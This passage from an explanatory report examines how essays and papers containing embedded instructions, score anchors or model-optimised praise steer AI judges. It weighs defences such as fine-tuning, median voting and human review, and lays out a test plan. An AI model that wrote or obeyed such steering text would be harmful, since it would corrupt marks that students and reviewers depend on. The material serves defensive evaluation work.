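If ordinary text fools a judge, a developer can retrain the judge instead of filtering the text. For *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned each judge on 10,000 examples, half correct answers and half wrong. The wrong answers included attack strings, alone and inside plausible solutions. The table shows false-positive rates on attack strings that were found with other model families and were not in the judge's training data.

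| Judge | Before training | Strings sampled at random | Equal share of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 30.4% | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Both judges still accepted at least 99.9% of correct answers. Random sampling failed for Omni-Judge because one kind of string dominated its training set. Giving equal weight to nine kinds of string fixed much of the problem, and the variety of strings mattered more than their number. Training on ten strings that covered all nine kinds lowered the rate to 4.0%, while training on the ten most widely effective strings raised it to 98.2%, far above the rate without training. On 3,954 strings from a later search, the judge trained on the balanced set had a rate of 12.3%.

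Fine-tuning can therefore fix a weakness that a filter can't, and it also prevented the training collapses described earlier. But these judges learned to reject short strings in answers to questions with a known solution, which is weak evidence of how they would respond to praise in an essay.

Xin and colleagues fine-tuned a reviewer model to resist embedded instructions. They trained one model to write passages that raise a paper's rating, trained the reviewer to rate the paper as if the passage were absent, and repeated the cycle. Before training, the reviewer accepted 30.1% of the papers that deserved rejection when they were clean and 48.3% when they contained the passages. Training lowered the second figure to 38.2%, undoing just over half of the increase. The first cycle alone lowered it to 40.5%. The trained reviewer was no worse on clean papers, where it wrongly accepted 29.5%. This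 defence requires access to the model's weights, so a school that rents a commercial judge cannot use it.

### Several judges and human review

A school could also ask several judges and take the median mark. If a student steers one of three judges and the marks are 3, 3 and 5, the median is still 3, although the mean is 3.67. If the student steers two, the median is 5. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that majority voting made judging more resistant to embedded instructions, and proves that the majority verdict stays correct as long as most judges would each keep the same correct verdict. *RoPoLL* (2026) shows that no way of combining scores can guarantee the right answer once most judges are corrupted, unless something more is known about how the corrupted judges fail.

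Judges also share errors, and *RoPoLL* puts the typical correlation between them at 0.3 to 0.7. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces noise only as much as this number of independent judges would:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.4 amount to 2.1 effective votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated about 2.2 for a real panel of nine, which did little or no better than its best member. No vote removes steering that moves every judge in the same direction, so a developer should test judges and pick ones that are steered by different texts.

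Injected passages, like reworded abstracts, can make ratings agree more closely. Xin and colleagues had one model produce four ratings per paper. On 140 papers where their defence later worked, injected passages cut the average standard deviation of the four ratings from 0.88 to 0.09. Typically, all four ratings became 6, the lowest passing rating.

Human review works best where a small error would change the decision. Estonia's upper secondary exam has two people mark each essay independently, and a third marks it if their scores differ by more than 30%. According to Karjus and colleagues, this happened to 5.5% of 7,220 essays in 2023 and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024. They suggest replacing one of the two markers with a language model, or having people concentrate on borderline essays.

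The first option can miss steered essays. If the 30% refers to the full scale, the two marks, each out of 27, have to differ by more than 8.1 points to trigger a third. The instruction in their own experiment added 6.43 points on average. If the human and the model would otherwise have agreed, a typical steered essay would not get a third mark, and the average of its two marks would rise by about 3.2 points.

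Reviewing borderline essays, by contrast, catches small shifts of any kind but misses an instruction that moves an essay from 2 to 5, because the new score is above the range that a teacher checks. The school therefore also needs to review a random sample of clear passes. If 1% of these are steered, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one steered essay.

Most of the measures cover only part of the problem.

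| Measure | Anchors | Suggestion | Embedded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out earlier scores | Yes, if they come from the grading system | No | No |
| Judge only visible text | Hidden ones | Hidden wording | Hidden ones |
| Filter or detector | Untested | Rarely | Often |
| Fine-tuning | Untested | Untested | Partly |
| Several judges | If most judges resist | If most judges resist | If most judges resist |
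| Human review near the cutoff | Small shifts | Small shifts | Small shifts |

### A test plan

The developer should test the whole pipeline, including its filters and cutoff. A first clean run identifies texts near the cutoff, such as those within half a point of it. The pipeline then scores each of these texts four more times. One run adds a neutral sentence and serves as the second clean run. The other three separately add an earlier score, a claim of quality and an embedded instruction. Everything else stays the same, as in the *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* tests by Li and colleagues.

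The number of texts depends on how often the decision differs between the neutral run and a steered run. If f is the share of texts whose decision differs and Δ is the change in the acceptance rate, then a test at the 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting the change with about

n = 7.85 · f / Δ²

texts. For a change of 5 percentage points, Δ is 0.05.

| Decisions that differ | Texts needed |
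|---|---|
| 5% | 160 |
| 15% | 470 |
| 25% | 790 |
| 42% | 1,320 |

The last row matches the noisy judge in the earlier example. Detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 55% with two separate groups of texts would take about 1,560 texts per group, so pairing usually saves a lot of work.

The compliance test by Kapetanovic and colleagues can be used to check the formula. Its 219 pairs produced an interval of about ±4.6 percentage points, which implies that f was about 12%. With that many pairs, a real change of 5 points would reach significance only 57% of the time. Under the formula, about 370 pairs are needed to raise that chance to 80%.

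A developer who doesn't yet know f could start with 800 texts near the cutoff. Because the plan tests three kinds of steering, correcting for chance results takes about a third more texts. The developer also needs a random sample of ordinary texts, because steering has a larger effect near the cutoff than it does overall. If 20% of texts are near the cutoff, and steering raises the acceptance rate by 20 points for those texts and by 1 point for the rest, the overall rise is 4.8 points.

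Plain instructions, which GPT-5.4 resisted in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, are too easy a test. When Xin and colleagues used passages written by a model trained for that purpose, GPT-5.4's false-positive rate rose from 32.7% to 51.6%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 19.9% to 84.1%. The test should therefore include texts refined against the judge and any filter.

A pipeline also needs a separate test on honest texts, because a defense can lower their scores. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a warning in the prompt reduced the success rate of attacks by at most 5 percentage points but lowered the scores of clean papers by 2.8 to 4.1 points. For detectors, the honest texts should include difficult cases, such as essays about AI that quote an instruction. If a detector flags none of 300 honest texts, its false-alarm rate for such texts is probably below 1%. Zhao and colleagues had no false alarms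 on 30 papers about attacks on AI systems, but with so few papers, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 10%.

The developer should repeat the test whenever the model version changes and record each version's results separately. Part of the test set should stay the same, so that the developer can compare versions on identical texts. The rest should come from a new clean run, because texts near the cutoff for one version may be clear passes or failures for the next. Running 800 texts four times each, both with and without the protective measures, takes 6,400 calls. That would cost between about $1 and $46 at the prices Rangel and Davalos estimated for marking essays with open-weight models.
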